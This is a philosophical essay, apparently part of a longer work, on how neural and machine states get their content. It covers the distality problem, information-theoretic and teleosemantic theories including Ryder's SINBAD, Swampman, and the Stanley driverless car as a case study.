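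None of this settles whether the cells are about faces or the light from them. The stimulated patient's report doesn't settle it either. He reported seeing a face when neither a face nor the light from one had caused the activity, but someone who thinks the state is about face-looking things can explain his report equally well by saying that he seemed to see something that looked like a face.

### The light always does at least as well

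A face affects a visual cell only through light, and the light affects the cell only through the retina, the thalamus (a relay deep in the brain) and earlier visual areas. The *distality problem* is to explain why the cell's activity is about the distant face rather than something nearer to the cell in this chain. Artiga and Sebastián argue that if a state represents whatever it depends on most, activity in the face area will normally represent activity in the thalamus.

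Information theory makes the argument precise. Let *F* be whether a face is present, *L* the complete pattern of light reaching the eye, and *R* the cell's response. They form a chain if the face affects the response only through the light, so that once we know the light, learning whether there is a face doesn't change the probability of any response:

P(r | l, f) = P(r | l)

We can split the information that *R* shares with *L* and *F* together in two ways:

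I(R; L, F) = I(R; L) + I(R; F | L)

I(R; L, F) = I(R; F) + I(R; L | F)

The term I(R; F | L) is the extra information that the face gives about the response when we already know the light. In a chain it is zero. Setting the two right-hand sides equal then gives:

I(R; L) = I(R; F) + I(R; L | F)

The last term can't be negative, so I(R; L) is at least as large as I(R; F). This is the *data-processing inequality*. The best the face can do is tie, and a tie requires that once we know whether a face is present, the light tells us nothing more about the response. The weak responses to faces without brightness contrast suggest that real cells don't meet this condition. (Sebastián and Artiga, in *Can Informational Theories account for Metarepresentation?*, print the inequality as strict, but the theorem allows ties.)

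For example, suppose a face is present half the time. Faces are sometimes in shadow and photographs sometimes look like faces, so the light is face-like 90 percent of the time when a face is present and 10 percent of the time when one is absent. The cell fires 90 percent of the time when the light is face-like and 10 percent of the time when it is not. Its firing then shares 0.53 bits of information with the light but only 0.32 bits with the presence of a face.

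The theorem compares averages, but Usher's trigger condition compares the probabilities of particular events, so the trigger condition needs its own argument. In the example, the cell fires 82 percent of the time when a face is present and 90 percent of the time when face-like light is present. In general, the rate for faces is an average of the rates for the patterns of light that faces send to the eye, so at least one pattern must trigger the cell at least as reliably as faces do. Averaging caused the same problem for the class of mammals.

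The inequality also implies that a face cell can't carry more information about faces than the light does, or more than the whole output of the retina if all the cell's input comes from there. As *Use and usability* explains, the retina's output contains the information needed to identify an object, but not in a form that later cells could extract with a simple weighted sum. Further processing puts it in that form, which is why the brain needs the later cells. A measure of total information doesn't reflect this improvement in format.

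Eliasmith says that a cone cell in the retina represents roughly the rate at which photons strike it, and this seems right. But face-selective cells in the temporal lobe also depend statistically more on light than on faces. A statistical theory that gives the cone a nearby referent and the face cell a distant one needs something besides the strength of dependence to justify the difference.

### A dog in a field

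Eliasmith discusses the problem using the example of a person who sees a dog in a field. He points out that the person's "dog" state doesn't depend on any particular photons, because a retinal cell absorbs each photon while the state continues. This is true, but the real alternative to the dog is a kind of light, and many different photons can make up the same pattern. He therefore considers a better alternative, the set of all photons that have ever bounced off the dog, taken just before they reach the retina. He thinks there are three reasons to prefer the dog, even if the state depends on this set just as much.

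One reason to choose the dog over the light is simplicity. The photons are hard to specify, and one thing they have in common is that they bounced off the dog. Suppose a dog is in view half the time, equally often in sun, in shade and at dusk, and sends a different pattern of light in each. The state fires at 90 percent of dogs and 10 percent of everything else. It shares 0.53 bits with the presence of a dog but only 0.10 bits with the presence of the sunlit pattern, so the dog is a much better match than any single pattern. "Any of the three patterns" also shares 0.53 bits, and it is reasonable to break this tie by choosing the dog, the simpler candidate.

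The tie breaks when something other than a dog sends the same light. For example, if a life-size photograph of a dog sets off the state, "any of the three patterns" predicts the firing better than "dog" does. A theorist who still chooses "dog" because it is simpler is no longer choosing the candidate with the highest dependence.

Another reason is that dogs affect several senses at once. They are furry, noisy and smelly, so light accounts for only part of what the "dog" state depends on. This counts against light alone, but not against everything the senses receive. Suppose a dog is nearby on 100 of 200 occasions. The person sees but doesn't hear it on 50 of them, and hears but doesn't see it on the other 50. The state fires on all 100 and on no others. The dog then shares a full bit with the state, while "dog-like light or not" shares only 0.31 bits. But "dog-like light or sound" also shares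 a full bit. If a recording of barking also sets off the state on 10 of the occasions without a dog, this combination shares 0.99 bits and the dog only 0.76. If *L* stands for everything the senses receive, the theorem guarantees that the dog can't share more information with the state than *L* does, because the dog affects the state only through the senses.

Eliasmith adds that even someone who only sees the dog will infer how it smells and feels, and he thinks these inferred parts of the state depend on the dog and not on photons. But the person infers them from the light and from past experience, so the dog they are now seeing still affects those parts of the state only through the light.

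He expects a critic to combine light, sound waves and scent molecules into one candidate, and replies that we should choose the dog because it is the source of all of them. We can partly describe being a common source in statistical terms, since the dog explains why the sight and the barking tend to occur together. But a theory based on common sources differs from one based on whatever a state depends on most.

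Eliasmith's third reason is based on how the person uses the "dog" state. It leads them to ascribe properties such as viciousness, which a set of photons can't have. This may be his most intuitive reason, but it assumes that we already know what the person is ascribing. If the "dog" state were about a pattern of light, the state it leads to might mean "this light often comes before a bite". Eliasmith partly concedes this when he says that if we described the referents as photons, we probably wouldn't take the person to be ascribing viciousness. He ends by appealing to the vocabulary of other sciences, as he did with velocities and flashes, which again goes beyond the state's statistics.

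Rupert's restriction to natural kinds doesn't solve the problem either. As Artiga and Sebastián note, his standard for natural kinds is generous and probably admits photons and some types of neural activity. If it does, they remain candidates for what the cell represents. If it doesn't, no state could represent them, although some states surely do.

### Keeping the referent outside the computation

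Eliasmith also has a rule for neural activity inside the chain. To show why it is needed, he describes a person reaching for a pen. The brain sends a command to the arm and a copy to a group of neurons called an *emulator*, which predicts the signals that will come back from the arm. The prediction arrives before the real signals, so the brain can start slowing the arm in time. The emulator's activity depends most on the returning signals, which are also neural activity, but Eliasmith thinks the emulator's activity is about the position of the arm.

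He therefore requires that a referent not "fall under the computational description" of the system. If the brain's computations explain why one neural state depends on another, the first can't refer to the second. This rules out the returning signals and leaves the arm's position as the referent. It also rules out the thalamus as the referent of a face cell.

The rule still allows some states to be about the brain. Eliasmith imagines someone watching a live scan of their own brain and thinking about a neural state on the screen. The thought depends on that state through the scanner and the eyes. No computation inside the brain accounts for this dependence, so the thought can refer to the state.

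Artiga and Sebastián object that the rule allows too many possible referents. Light and things that look like faces are outside the brain, so the rule doesn't exclude them, and the cell's activity can depend on either at least as strongly as on faces. This objection seems decisive. The rule has a similar problem with control of movement. The neurons that hold the eye in place affect its position only through the muscles, so by the data-processing inequality, their activity depends on what the muscles do at least as much as on where the eye points. The muscles aren't part of the nervous system, so the rule allows them to be the referent.

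They also object that the rule excludes too much, because some neural states represent other states of the brain or the body. They are right about the brain, since people can notice that they are seeing something red without using a scanner, and the neural state involved in noticing this presumably gets its information through the brain's own computations. The objection is weaker for the body, because Eliasmith allows the positions of the arm and the eye to be referents.

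Their third objection is that the rule is circular. Many philosophers think that computations operate on representations. If so, we must know which states are representations, and how their contents are related, before we can tell which states are computationally related. But the rule is supposed to help determine those contents. Sebastián and Artiga acknowledge that this view of computation is controversial. Eliasmith could avoid the circle by describing how one neuron's spikes transform another's without mentioning what either means. This is easier for single neurons than for populations. He says that we identify many representations by their contents, as when we call a group of cells the "horizontal eye position" population. In those cases, he would need to describe the computation without relying on the contents.

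Sebastián and Artiga also complain that the rule is ad hoc, since its main justification seems to be that the theory fails without it. This is a little unfair, because Eliasmith has another reason to keep relations among internal states from fixing the referent. He points out that theories that base meaning on such relations have trouble explaining how those states can be true or false of the world. But this is a reason to look for a referent outside the brain, and it doesn't favor the face over the light.

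### States about other states

A *metarepresentation* is a state that represents another representation. The belief "I am seeing something red" is one, because it is about a visual state. Metarepresentations may help people understand their own minds and other people's. On *higher-order theories* of consciousness, a visual state is conscious only if another state represents it. Whether these theories are true should depend on evidence, but Eliasmith's rule would make them false by definition if the higher-order state gets its information through the brain's computations.

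Without the rule, a theory has to use statistics to distinguish states about the world from states about other states (metarepresentations), and Sebastián and Artiga argue that this can't be done. They describe someone watching a red object move. One set of visual areas processes its color and another its motion, and a later state combines the two. Intuitively, the later state is about a red moving object. But the object affects it only through the states of those areas, so the later state depends on them at least as much as on the object. A theory that assigns content by the highest dependence could therefore count ordinary perception as metarepresentation.

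Usher's indicator condition doesn't reliably prevent this. For instance, if the system has only these three states, no other state can be a better sign that the two earlier ones are active.

The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose a person meets 100 red things. A visual state, SEE-RED, fires at 60 of them and at 20 things that aren't red. A second state, I-SEE-RED, fires on 54 of those 60 occasions and on 10 of those 20. But many of the red things are strawberries, and their smell can set off I-SEE-RED directly. The smell does this for 36 of the 40 red things that did not set off SEE-RED.

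| Comparison | Red things | SEE-RED |
|---|---|---|
| How often each triggers I-SEE-RED | 90 of 100 (0.90) | 64 of 80 (0.80) |

I-SEE-RED is also a better sign of a red thing than SEE-RED is. A red thing is present 90 percent of the time when I-SEE-RED fires, and 75 percent of the time when SEE-RED fires. As long as the smell and other candidates trigger I-SEE-RED less reliably than red things do, Usher's conditions imply that it is about red things and not about seeing. The data-processing inequality doesn't prevent this result, because the smell affects I-SEE-RED without going through SEE-RED.

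This second kind of case needs special circumstances, as Sebastián and Artiga admit, but it shows that the content of a person's thoughts about their own mind could depend on whether red things happen to have a smell, which is hard to accept. The first kind of case is the distality problem again, with the nearer candidate inside the head, but the problem is harder to accept here. We could say that a frog's state is about a pattern of light and still explain why the frog snaps at flies. But believing that something is red and believing that one is seeing red support different abilities. For example, someone who suspects the lighting is odd can give up the first belief and keep the second.

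Sebastián and Artiga think functions might help, since one state could have the function of indicating things in the world and another the function of indicating visual states. But they see a risk for statistical theories, because if the function alone can determine the right referent, and that referent often isn't the one with the highest dependence, it is unclear what the dependence contributes.

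### Has anyone observed a neural representation?

Thomson and Piccinini (2018), in *Neural Representations Observed*, argue that neuroscientists routinely observe and manipulate representations in the laboratory, so representations are no longer just something theorists assume. On their view, a sensory signal counts as a representation if it carries information about something outside the system, a range of similar signals maps systematically onto a range of similar external states, and the system uses the signals to guide behavior. For a motor signal, the information is about a future state of the body or environment, and the signal must help bring that state about.

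The work on faces partly meets these criteria. Recordings show that the cells carry information, and stimulation shows that activity in the face area affects what a person sees and reports. But the criteria don't settle whether the cells represent the face or the light coming from it. Thomson and Piccinini count a signal as carrying information about anything whose probability it raises, and a face cell's firing raises the probability of both a face and face-like light. Their full definition also requires that the system have the function of producing the signal and that the signal be able to guide behavior *with respect to* what it represents. Any reason to favor the face would have to come from these two requirements, but an experimenter could observe everything the cell does without settling what its function is.

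Facchin, in *Neural Representations Unobserved*, argues that nobody has observed *structural* representations in neural activity. A structural representation represents something by resembling its structure, as a map does. Facchin requires the representation's parts to correspond one-to-one with parts of the thing represented, and some relation among the representation's parts to mirror a relation among the thing's parts. The resemblance must also guide action, even when the system isn't in contact with the thing, and the system must be able to detect its errors. He considers single neurons, neural maps and larger patterns of activity, and concludes that none qualifies.

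The two positions conflict less than their titles suggest. If a face cell fires equally strongly at a large dim face and a small bright one, it fails Facchin's test in the way a map would if one dot stood for both Paris and Rome. It could still meet Thomson and Piccinini's criteria, because a systematic mapping between similar signals and similar stimuli needn't be one-to-one. Facchin also notes that a representation is a relation between neural activity and its target, so looking at the activity can reveal at most one side of the relation. That seems right, and the dispute about faces is over the target.

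Philosophers on both sides of the distality problem appeal to what neuroscientists say. Eliasmith based his hypothesis partly on how neuroscientists already talk, while Artiga and Sebastián object that contents such as "thalamus activity" and "face-looking thing" seem to conflict with what cognitive scientists claim. In *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term 'representation'?* (Middlebrooks, 2025), Luis Favela and Edouard Machery describe their survey of how about 800 neuroscientists, psychologists, philosophers and other researchers use the term. In one scenario, a person in a scanner sees pictures of faces, cars and other things, and activity rises in part of the brain. Respondents rated on a seven-point scale whether they would say that the activity is about the stimulus, conveys information about it or represents it. They tended to choose the middle of the scale.

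In Favela and Machery's survey, neuroscientists were extremely reluctant to say that brain activity *misrepresents* anything, even when a house triggers activity that normally goes with faces. Favela and Machery conclude that neuroscientists use the word "represent" both for representations, which can be wrong, and for natural signs, which can't, as smoke is a sign of fire. The philosopher Rosa Cao doubts that the survey captured how researchers use the word in the cases where they use it confidently. But if Favela and Machery are right, a neuroscientist who says "this cell represents faces" may mean only that its firing carries information about faces, which is true even if the firing depends more strongly on the light.

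## Cortical cells that track sources of correlation: does content need function?

Eliasmith argued that a "dog" state is about the dog partly because the dog is the common source of what a person sees, hears and smells. The philosopher Dan Ryder built a theory of content on common sources. In *Sinbad*, Favorov and Ryder (2004) proposed that individual cells in the cortex find the hidden causes of correlations in their inputs. Ryder adds that tracking such a cause is the cell's biological function, and that the cell represents the cause because it has this function. The theories of Usher, Rupert and Eliasmith don't use biological function, so the disagreement between Ryder and Usher is a good test of whether a statistical theory needs it.

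The SINBAD theory ("Set of INteracting BAckpropagating Dendrites") concerns pyramidal cells, which make up 70 to 80 percent of the neurons in the cortex. Each cell receives input through several large branches, called principal dendrites. Each dendrite passes activity to the cell body, and the total determines the cell's output. According to *On thinking of kinds* (Ryder, 2006), each dendrite keeps adjusting its connections until it contributes as much as each of the others, whatever the input.

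### Two dendrites and a bird

Kursun (2004), in *Sinbad Automation Of Scientific Process*, gives equations for a cell with two dendrites. The cell's output *A* is the sum of their contributions, D₁ + D₂. In the simplest version, the error for the first dendrite is:

error₁ = A − 2D₁ = D₂ − D₁

The second dendrite's error has the same size but the opposite sign. When a dendrite contributes less than its partner, it strengthens whichever of its connections are active at that moment, and when it contributes more, it weakens them.

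In Ryder's illustration, one dendrite has connections from a beak detector and a green-ball detector, and the other from a feather detector and a whistle detector. The table follows the cell through five events. Some of the numbers are invented, and each adjustment is assumed to be a quarter of the error.

| Event | Dendrite 1 | Dendrite 2 | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball and whistle, by coincidence | 40 | 40 | None |
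| Ball alone | 40 | 0 | Ball connection falls to 30 |
| Whistle alone | 0 | 40 | Whistle connection falls to 30 |
| Bird | 30 | 50 | Beak rises to 35, feather falls to 45 |
| Another bird | 35 | 45 | Beak rises to 37.5, feather falls to 42.5 |

If this continues, the ball and whistle connections fall toward zero, because balls and whistles coincide only by chance, while the beak and feather connections both approach 40. The cell then produces about 80 units for a bird and almost nothing for anything else, although none of its inputs was a "bird detector". It has become tuned to birds, the hidden source of the correlation between beaks and feathers, which occur together because birds share an evolutionary lineage.

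(Two dendrites that never fire also agree perfectly. Kursun's full version prevents this with an extra term that pushes the output to vary.)

Dendrites may also combine their inputs in more complicated ways. Ryder imagines a cell with detectors for birds and George Washington on one dendrite, and for roundness and silveriness on the other. No two of these correlate consistently, but "a bird or Washington, and not both" correlates with "round and silvery", and the source of that correlation is the American quarter. Kursun simulated a harder problem. He mixed a picture of bushes and grass with a random picture, pixel by pixel, so that the bushes were invisible, and then mixed the same picture of bushes with a second random picture. One dendrite received the first random picture and its mixture, and the other received the second pair. Without guidance, the simulated cell learned to reproduce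 the bushes.

This is good evidence that the rule can find a hidden source, but not that real dendrites follow it. Usher notes that the rule uses the number of dendrites on the cell (the 2 in the equation), which a single dendrite may be unable to detect, especially as others grow or die. He also worries the rule could be too powerful. People can't work out the structure of the solar system just by watching the planets move, so a learning rule that could do so would be a poor model of human learning.

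Most of a cortical cell's inputs come from other cortical cells. A cell that has tuned to cats can therefore help another tune to mice, and a cell tuned to tigers may fire at a twitching tail or even a footprint. As more cells tune this way, the connections among them come to mirror the relations among the things they have tuned to. Ryder calls this mirroring an *isomorphism*. *Problems of representation II* (Ryder, 2009) compares it to an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system. If you know where the Earth will be in two months, you can turn the model Earth to that position and read off where Venus will be. On his theory, the cortex fills in missing information in much the same way.

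### The best match and the best explanation

It would be natural to expect such a cell to depend more on birds than on anything else, but it doesn't. Suppose birds are present half the time. Each sign of a bird, such as a signal from the beak detector, occurs on 90 percent of occasions with a bird and 10 percent of those without, independently of the other signs. Each dendrite responds to one sign, and all contribute equally. These are the amounts of mutual information with the cell's output:

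| Candidate | Two dendrites | Five dendrites |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a bird is present | 0.74 bits | 0.96 bits |
| Whether one particular sign is present | 0.82 bits | 0.68 bits |
| How many of the signs are present | 1.50 bits | 2.27 bits |

With two dendrites, the cell depends more on the beak signal than on birds, but with five it depends more on birds than on any single sign, because it has more independent evidence of them. It always depends most on the number of signs, for the same reason that dependence on light was stronger than dependence on faces. If a state represents whatever it depends on most, then this cell represents its own inputs.

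Ryder avoids this conclusion by asking what explains the agreement among the cell's dendrites, rather than what the cell depends on most. Birds explain why the signs occur together, but the number of signs is only a count of them. Ryder's reason for choosing the bird comes from how the cell learns, whereas Eliasmith had to break ties by appealing to simplicity or the vocabulary of science.

Good light also helps explain why visual detectors agree, since none of them fires in the dark. Ryder's theory may therefore face the objection he makes to theories based on the highest correlation, including Usher's, which is that they imply a state means something like "a tuba at close range in good light". He could reply that light helps the ball detector just as much, so it doesn't explain why beaks occur with feathers and not with balls. A child who has only ever seen robins is a harder case, because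 both the robin lineage and the bird lineage help explain why that child's dendrites agree, and it isn't obvious which of them the cell is about.

### What Ryder adds to the statistics

Ryder explains the role of function with an imaginary machine. It takes in an object, makes a mold of it, shrinks the mold, fills it with plastic and ejects a small model. If it takes in Charles Lindbergh's airplane, the *Spirit of St. Louis*, the result is a model of that airplane, even if the machine was wandering on its own and nobody chose the plane. The plane is the *template*. The machine's design also matters, because it makes the machine copy shape but not density. If a rock falls in through the exit and leaves a lump on the wing, the result is a bad model of the airplane, not a model of the rock.

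On Ryder's view, evolution designed the cortex to build models of regularities in the world. Each cell has the general function of corresponding to some source of correlation. The particular source is the one that, in the cell's own history, helped its dendrites reach their present level of agreement. Ryder argues that evolution favored this arrangement because sources of correlation are useful for prediction. A cell tuned to such a source has many lines of evidence for it, and can still respond when some are missing. This evolutionary argument is plausible if the cortex really works this way. In his book outline *Models in the Brain*, Ryder treats SINBAD as only one possible version of the idea that the cortex builds models.

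The theory explains error in terms of what helped the cell learn. Suppose a cell with five dendrites is becoming tuned to cats when a dog in bad light activates it. Three dendrites agree and two don't, so the learning rule pushes one of them toward responding to dogs. Later exposure to cats reverses this change. The dog affected the cell but hindered the agreement its dendrites eventually reached, so Ryder compares the dog to the rock in the machine. The cell represents cats, so its response to the dog was an error. If dogs had kept appearing until the cell settled on them, it would represent dogs. If cats and dogs both explained its success, it would be "equivocal" between the two.

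This also gives an answer about mimics that conditional probabilities couldn't. A predator that learned from bees before any drone flies arrived would have a state about bees, even if the flies later triggered that state just as reliably.

Twin cases work similarly. In 1975 the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, whose rivers contain XYZ, a liquid that looks like water but is chemically different. A person on Earth and their double on Twin Earth respond identically to both liquids. Most philosophers accept Putnam's view that the person on Earth thinks about H₂O and the double thinks about XYZ. Usher's conditions can't separate the two, because their responses have the same probabilities, but Ryder's theory can, because different liquids tuned their cells.

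Ryder's main aim was to explain how a state can represent a kind. Something can be clear, liquid and drinkable without being water, as XYZ is. He follows philosophers such as Richard Boyd and Ruth Millikan in treating a kind as a cluster of properties that go together for some underlying reason. A cell whose function is to correspond to that reason can represent water itself, not just a list of water's properties. Screwdrivers and Halloween are kinds too, because a shared purpose or tradition explains why their properties cluster. Rupert needed a list of scientific kinds to exclude "cats at dusk", and such a list would also exclude screwdrivers. Ryder's account includes screwdrivers but excludes cats at dusk, because dusk doesn't help explain why whiskers go with fur.

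### Usher's reply

Usher welcomes the learning mechanism, which he thinks shows how a brain could come to detect kinds, but he objects that the functions are "totally redundant".

He argues that evolution gave the cell, at most, the job of making good predictions. A cell that tuned to cats might have tuned to dogs if its first random connections had been different, and it would have predicted just as well. He concludes that the cell is about cats because of what it interacted with and came to respond to, not because of its job of predicting.

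Usher is right that the general function doesn't determine whether a cell represents cats or dogs. In Ryder's later account, the template does that. But this makes Usher's point more pressing, because we can state the template, "the source that explains why these dendrites agree," in terms of causes and learning alone. A theorist could adopt that rule without saying what the cell is supposed to do, and still assign each cell the same referent as Ryder does. The function does supply a reason for using this rule. Experience changes a cell in many ways, including the shape of its dendrites, and Ryder can say that agreement among dendrites matters because the mechanism's function is to produce it.

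Usher would replace the functions with statistics about how well the animal categorizes things now. The brain's ordinary noise is then enough to produce error, without any malfunction. To show how this differs from a historical theory, he describes a 2001 study in which Freedman and colleagues trained monkeys to sort pictures of cats and dogs, then retrained them to sort them differently. Some cells in the prefrontal cortex changed what they responded to. Suppose a cell switched from responding to cats to responding to animals with long legs. Usher says that under a historical theory it should probably still count as a cat cell, whereas under his own it now represents long-legged animals.

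The example is a problem for theories on which a state keeps the content it first acquired. It is less of a problem for Ryder, who identifies the template by the cell's *current* success, so a cell that has fully retuned has a new referent. Usher anticipates this sort of reply and says it concedes his point, because present performance then determines which part of the history counts. That seems largely correct, but the two theories can still differ on mimics and twins, where present responses are the same and histories differ.

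Usher rejects the usual verdict that people on Twin Earth mean something different by "water" than we do. He thinks they mean the same thing, as long as they can identify their liquid as well as we identify ours. He adds that, for all we know, water in Europe and America differs in some particle that affects none of its properties. If so, Europeans and Americans would share no content on the historical view. Neural recordings couldn't settle this dispute, because the two liquids have the same effects on everyone's neurons.

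### If information is everywhere, why isn't representation?

A more serious problem for Usher's approach is that almost everything carries information about something. If a state represented whatever it depends on most, even tree rings and puddles would have content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) notes that the debate has focused on what a state represents rather than why it represents anything at all. Isomorphism does not answer the second question any better than statistics does, because a rock formation could happen to have exactly the shape of the *Spirit of St. Louis*.

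The usual remedy is *teleosemantics*, the family of theories on which a state's content depends on the function of that state, or of the system that makes or uses it. Dretske moved to such a theory in the 1980s, proposing that a representation has the function of indicating something. A tire gauge carries information about the temperature and volume of the air in a tire as well as its pressure, but it represents only the pressure, because its function is to indicate pressure. Tree rings are a by-product of how trees grow and have no such function.

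But having a function isn't enough. Evolution shaped the heart to beat faster during exercise, so heart rate has a function and carries information about exertion, but few people would say that it represents exertion. Most teleosemantic theories add a requirement about how a system uses a state. Millikan requires a producer and a consumer that evolution or learning has adapted to each other. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive, which helps them only if there is danger nearby. Ryder requires that the brain use its model to fill in missing information or guide action. Nicholas Shea requires, among other things, that the system bring about some outcome in response to a range of inputs. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes doesn't meet this requirement, but one that also responds to light barely meets it.

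These conditions exclude tree rings and puddles, but largely because the state must be used, which Eliasmith had already required without appealing to evolution. Functions add a standard for using a state correctly. If a rat's location signal has the function of guiding the rat to places, we can say that a rat with damaged wiring misuses the signal when it treats it as a signal about food. We couldn't say this from the statistics and the actual use alone.

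Functions also leave room for disagreement about content, even between theories that appeal to the same evolutionary history. When a frog snaps at a fly, on Millikan's theory its visual state means "frog food", because the frog's prey-catching system does its job only when there is food. On Karen Neander's theory, the state means something small, dark and moving, because the visual system can't respond to nutritional value. An invented case from Pietroski makes Millikan's answer look strange. Creatures called kimu acquire a mutation that makes them enjoy seeing red, so they climb a hill each morning to watch the sunrise. The climb happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Millikan accepts that the kimu's state means fewer snorf, even though a kimu would willingly walk up to a red flag surrounded by snorf.

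The required history varies too. For innate states, such as the frog's, it is usually natural selection. Humans did not evolve a state for footballs, so learned concepts like that one need another source of functions. Dretske and David Papineau appeal to learning through reward. Justin Garson argues that the brain's retention of some neural structures over others can count as selection. Ryder objects to relying on reward because people learn a lot just by watching. On his account, cells get their functions indirectly, from both the species' history, in which a mechanism for tuning them evolved, and each cell's own history, in which particular things tuned it.

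### Swampman

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by chance, assembling an exact physical duplicate of him. This duplicate, *Swampman*, greets Davidson's friends and discusses philosophy. He has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so if content requires a history, his thoughts are about nothing. *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics* calls this "the scariest threat by far" to standard teleosemantics. Usher's theory avoids the problem because Swampman sorts birds from balls as well as Davidson does and so, on that theory, has a state about birds.

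Millikan replies that science groups things that are alike for a reason. People resemble one another because of their shared ancestry, but Swampman resembles them by accident. He isn't a member of *Homo sapiens*, and our feeling that he has thoughts is no better evidence about what representation is than his human appearance is about his species.

Ryder's defense in *Teleosemantics and Swampman* has three steps. Most people agree that Swampman has no concept of Davidson's mother, because he has never had any contact with her. If SINBAD is true, the same reasoning applies to every cell in the cortex, including those for colors, because each needs a template and Swampman's have none. Ryder then allows Swampman a substitute for content. Swampman's brain matches the world as well as Davidson's does, so we can say for practical purposes that he opened the door because he expected to find someone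 inside. Finally, Ryder argues that Swampman has beliefs and desires. A state is a belief because of its causal role, such as responding to the senses, and Swampman's states have the right causal roles even though they are neither true nor false.

The first step depends heavily on a theory of the cortex that may be wrong. The second is more convincing, but Ryder concedes a lot in making it, since the match between brain and world explains Swampman's success at opening doors just as well as it explains Davidson's. Ryder's best evidence that something is still missing involves error. Suppose Davidson has an inaccurate idea of elms that fits beeches equally well. His past encounters with elms make it a mistaken idea of elms rather than of beeches, but nothing does this for Swampman, who has the same structure in his head. A theory based on Swampman's present responses would also have difficulty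 determining which tree the idea is about, if both trees trigger the state equally often.

Some philosophers avoid the Swampman objection by defining functions without reference to history, for example in terms of feedback. Hundertmark (2023) argues in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics* that all such theories face a dilemma.

Richmond (2025), in *What really lives in the swamp?*, accepts Millikan's point that Swampman can't serve as an example of a representing creature, but finds another use for him. To learn whether a can opener's color helps it open cans, we can imagine the can opener without its color and ask whether it would still work. Similarly, we can imagine away the selection history and ask whether the explanations that cognitive scientists actually give would still succeed. If they would, the history isn't what makes them succeed, and it doesn't matter whether Swampman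 belongs to any real kind.

This is a better test than asking whether Swampman seems to have thoughts, but the result probably depends on what is being explained. An account of how Davidson recognizes a friend's face today would also apply to Swampman, but an account of why people have face-selective cells would not, because it is partly about their ancestors. So a theorist who uses representations to explain present abilities needs less history than one who uses them to explain why those abilities exist.

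The dispute has reached machine learning. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, examine the claim that large AI models are converging on a single representation of reality. The evidence for this claim is that the models' internal activity is similar. They argue that, because of the disjunction problem, such similarities can't show what any of the models' internal states are about, and that researchers also need to find out what the states do inside each model. They favor Shea's view that Swampman starts out with no settled content but acquires it as he learns from feedback. On that view, a system can have content without having evolved.

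Ryder's theory seems stricter. After a year of watching birds, Swampman would have cells that birds had tuned, but evolution would still not have designed his cortex to tune them. However, Ryder also allows design by people, as with his model-making machine, which got its function from its builders.

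## Stanley the driverless car: the criteria applied to a robot

Ryder's model-making machine is imaginary, but engineers have built real machines whose internal states seem to be about the world. One is Stanley, a Volkswagen Touareg that drove itself through the Mojave desert on October 8, 2005, and won the Grand Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles run by the US defense research agency DARPA. In the first Grand Challenge, a year earlier, no robot had completed more than 5 percent of the course. In 2005, 23 robots raced and five finished. Stanley was the fastest, at just under seven hours.

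In 2008 Christopher Parisien and Paul Thagard used the car to ask what the computational structures inside a robot mean, and called the subject *robosemantics*. They argued that how Stanley senses and deals with its surroundings enables it to represent the world. They also argued that the car's example refutes semantic arguments against "strong" artificial intelligence, the claim that a suitably programmed computer would really have a mind.

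Stanley is a convenient case because its builders know what each part does. *Stanley* (Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, 2006) describes the car's sensors and software, and several things that went wrong.

### How the car found its way

Two hours before the start, DARPA gave each team a list of 2,935 points along the course, with the width of the corridor at each. The list gave a rough route but didn't show where the rocks were. At Beer Bottle Pass, the hardest stretch, Stanley drove on average 66 cm to the right of the corridor's center, and Thrun and colleagues suspect that driving 66 cm farther left would have been fatal in many places.

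To use its other sensors, the car needed a good estimate of its own position. A program called a *Kalman filter* produced this estimate by combining readings from a GPS receiver and compass, accelerometers, gyroscopes and wheel-speed sensors. The filter predicts the next readings from its current estimate, compares them with the actual readings, and corrects the estimate according to how reliable each source is. It therefore works backward from signals to the world, the direction Eliasmith calls the animal's perspective. In a test without GPS, the position estimate was off by only 1.7 meters after 1.3 kilometers.

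The filter tracked 15 quantities. Nine described the car's position, velocity and orientation, and the other six were constant errors, or biases, in its accelerometers and gyroscopes. Some of Stanley's states were therefore about its own sensors, much as some of a person's thoughts are about their own eyesight.

Five laser range finders on the roof scanned the ground ahead. The software turned each distance reading into a point in space and assigned the point to a cell in a grid. It then gave each cell one of three labels:

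- **Obstacle**, if two nearby points differed in height by more than a set amount, such as 15 cm.
- **Drivable**, if the cell had at least one reading but no such pair.
- **Unknown**, if the cell had no readings.

The simplest version of this test labeled 12.6 percent of the ground known to be drivable as an obstacle, enough to force the car off the road. This happened mostly because the lasers reached the ground as far as 30 meters ahead. At that distance, an error of half a degree in the car's estimated tilt moves a point up or down by about 26 cm, which makes flat ground look like a step.

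The builders noticed that these false steps mostly came from pairs of readings taken some time apart, because the error in the estimated tilt drifts. Their improved test allows for this by letting the variance of the error grow in proportion to the elapsed time. Suppose two readings taken 0.1 seconds apart differ in height by 20 cm, with a standard deviation of 2 cm. The probability that the real difference exceeds 15 cm is over 99 percent. If the readings are 2.5 seconds apart, the variance is 25 times as large and the standard deviation is 10 cm, so the probability drops to about 69 percent. A program that requires 95 percent would mark an obstacle in the first case but not in the second. (These numbers are invented.)

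A learning program then tuned the thresholds. A person drove the car over clear ground, and the program adjusted them so that the map labeled the car's track as drivable and a strip on either side as obstacles. On separate test data, the share of drivable ground labeled as an obstacle fell from 12.6 percent to 0.002 percent.

The laser map reached only about 22 meters, which was far enough for driving at 25 miles per hour but not at the 35 the team thought it needed. A color camera could see more than 70 meters ahead, but the color of drivable ground changes with the surface and the light. So the software took a patch that the laser map marked as drivable, located it in the camera image, and learned its colors. It then looked for connected ground of similar colors farther away. When Stanley moved from pavement to grass, the color model adapted in less than a second. The camera affected only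 the car's speed. If the camera image showed no clear path within 40 meters, the car slowed to 25 miles per hour so that the lasers could detect any obstacle in time.

### What does an obstacle cell represent?

When a cell in the laser map is labeled an obstacle, the representational vehicle is a value in the computer's memory, which we can call OBSTACLE. It might be about a rock, a difference in height, or the laser light returning to the roof.

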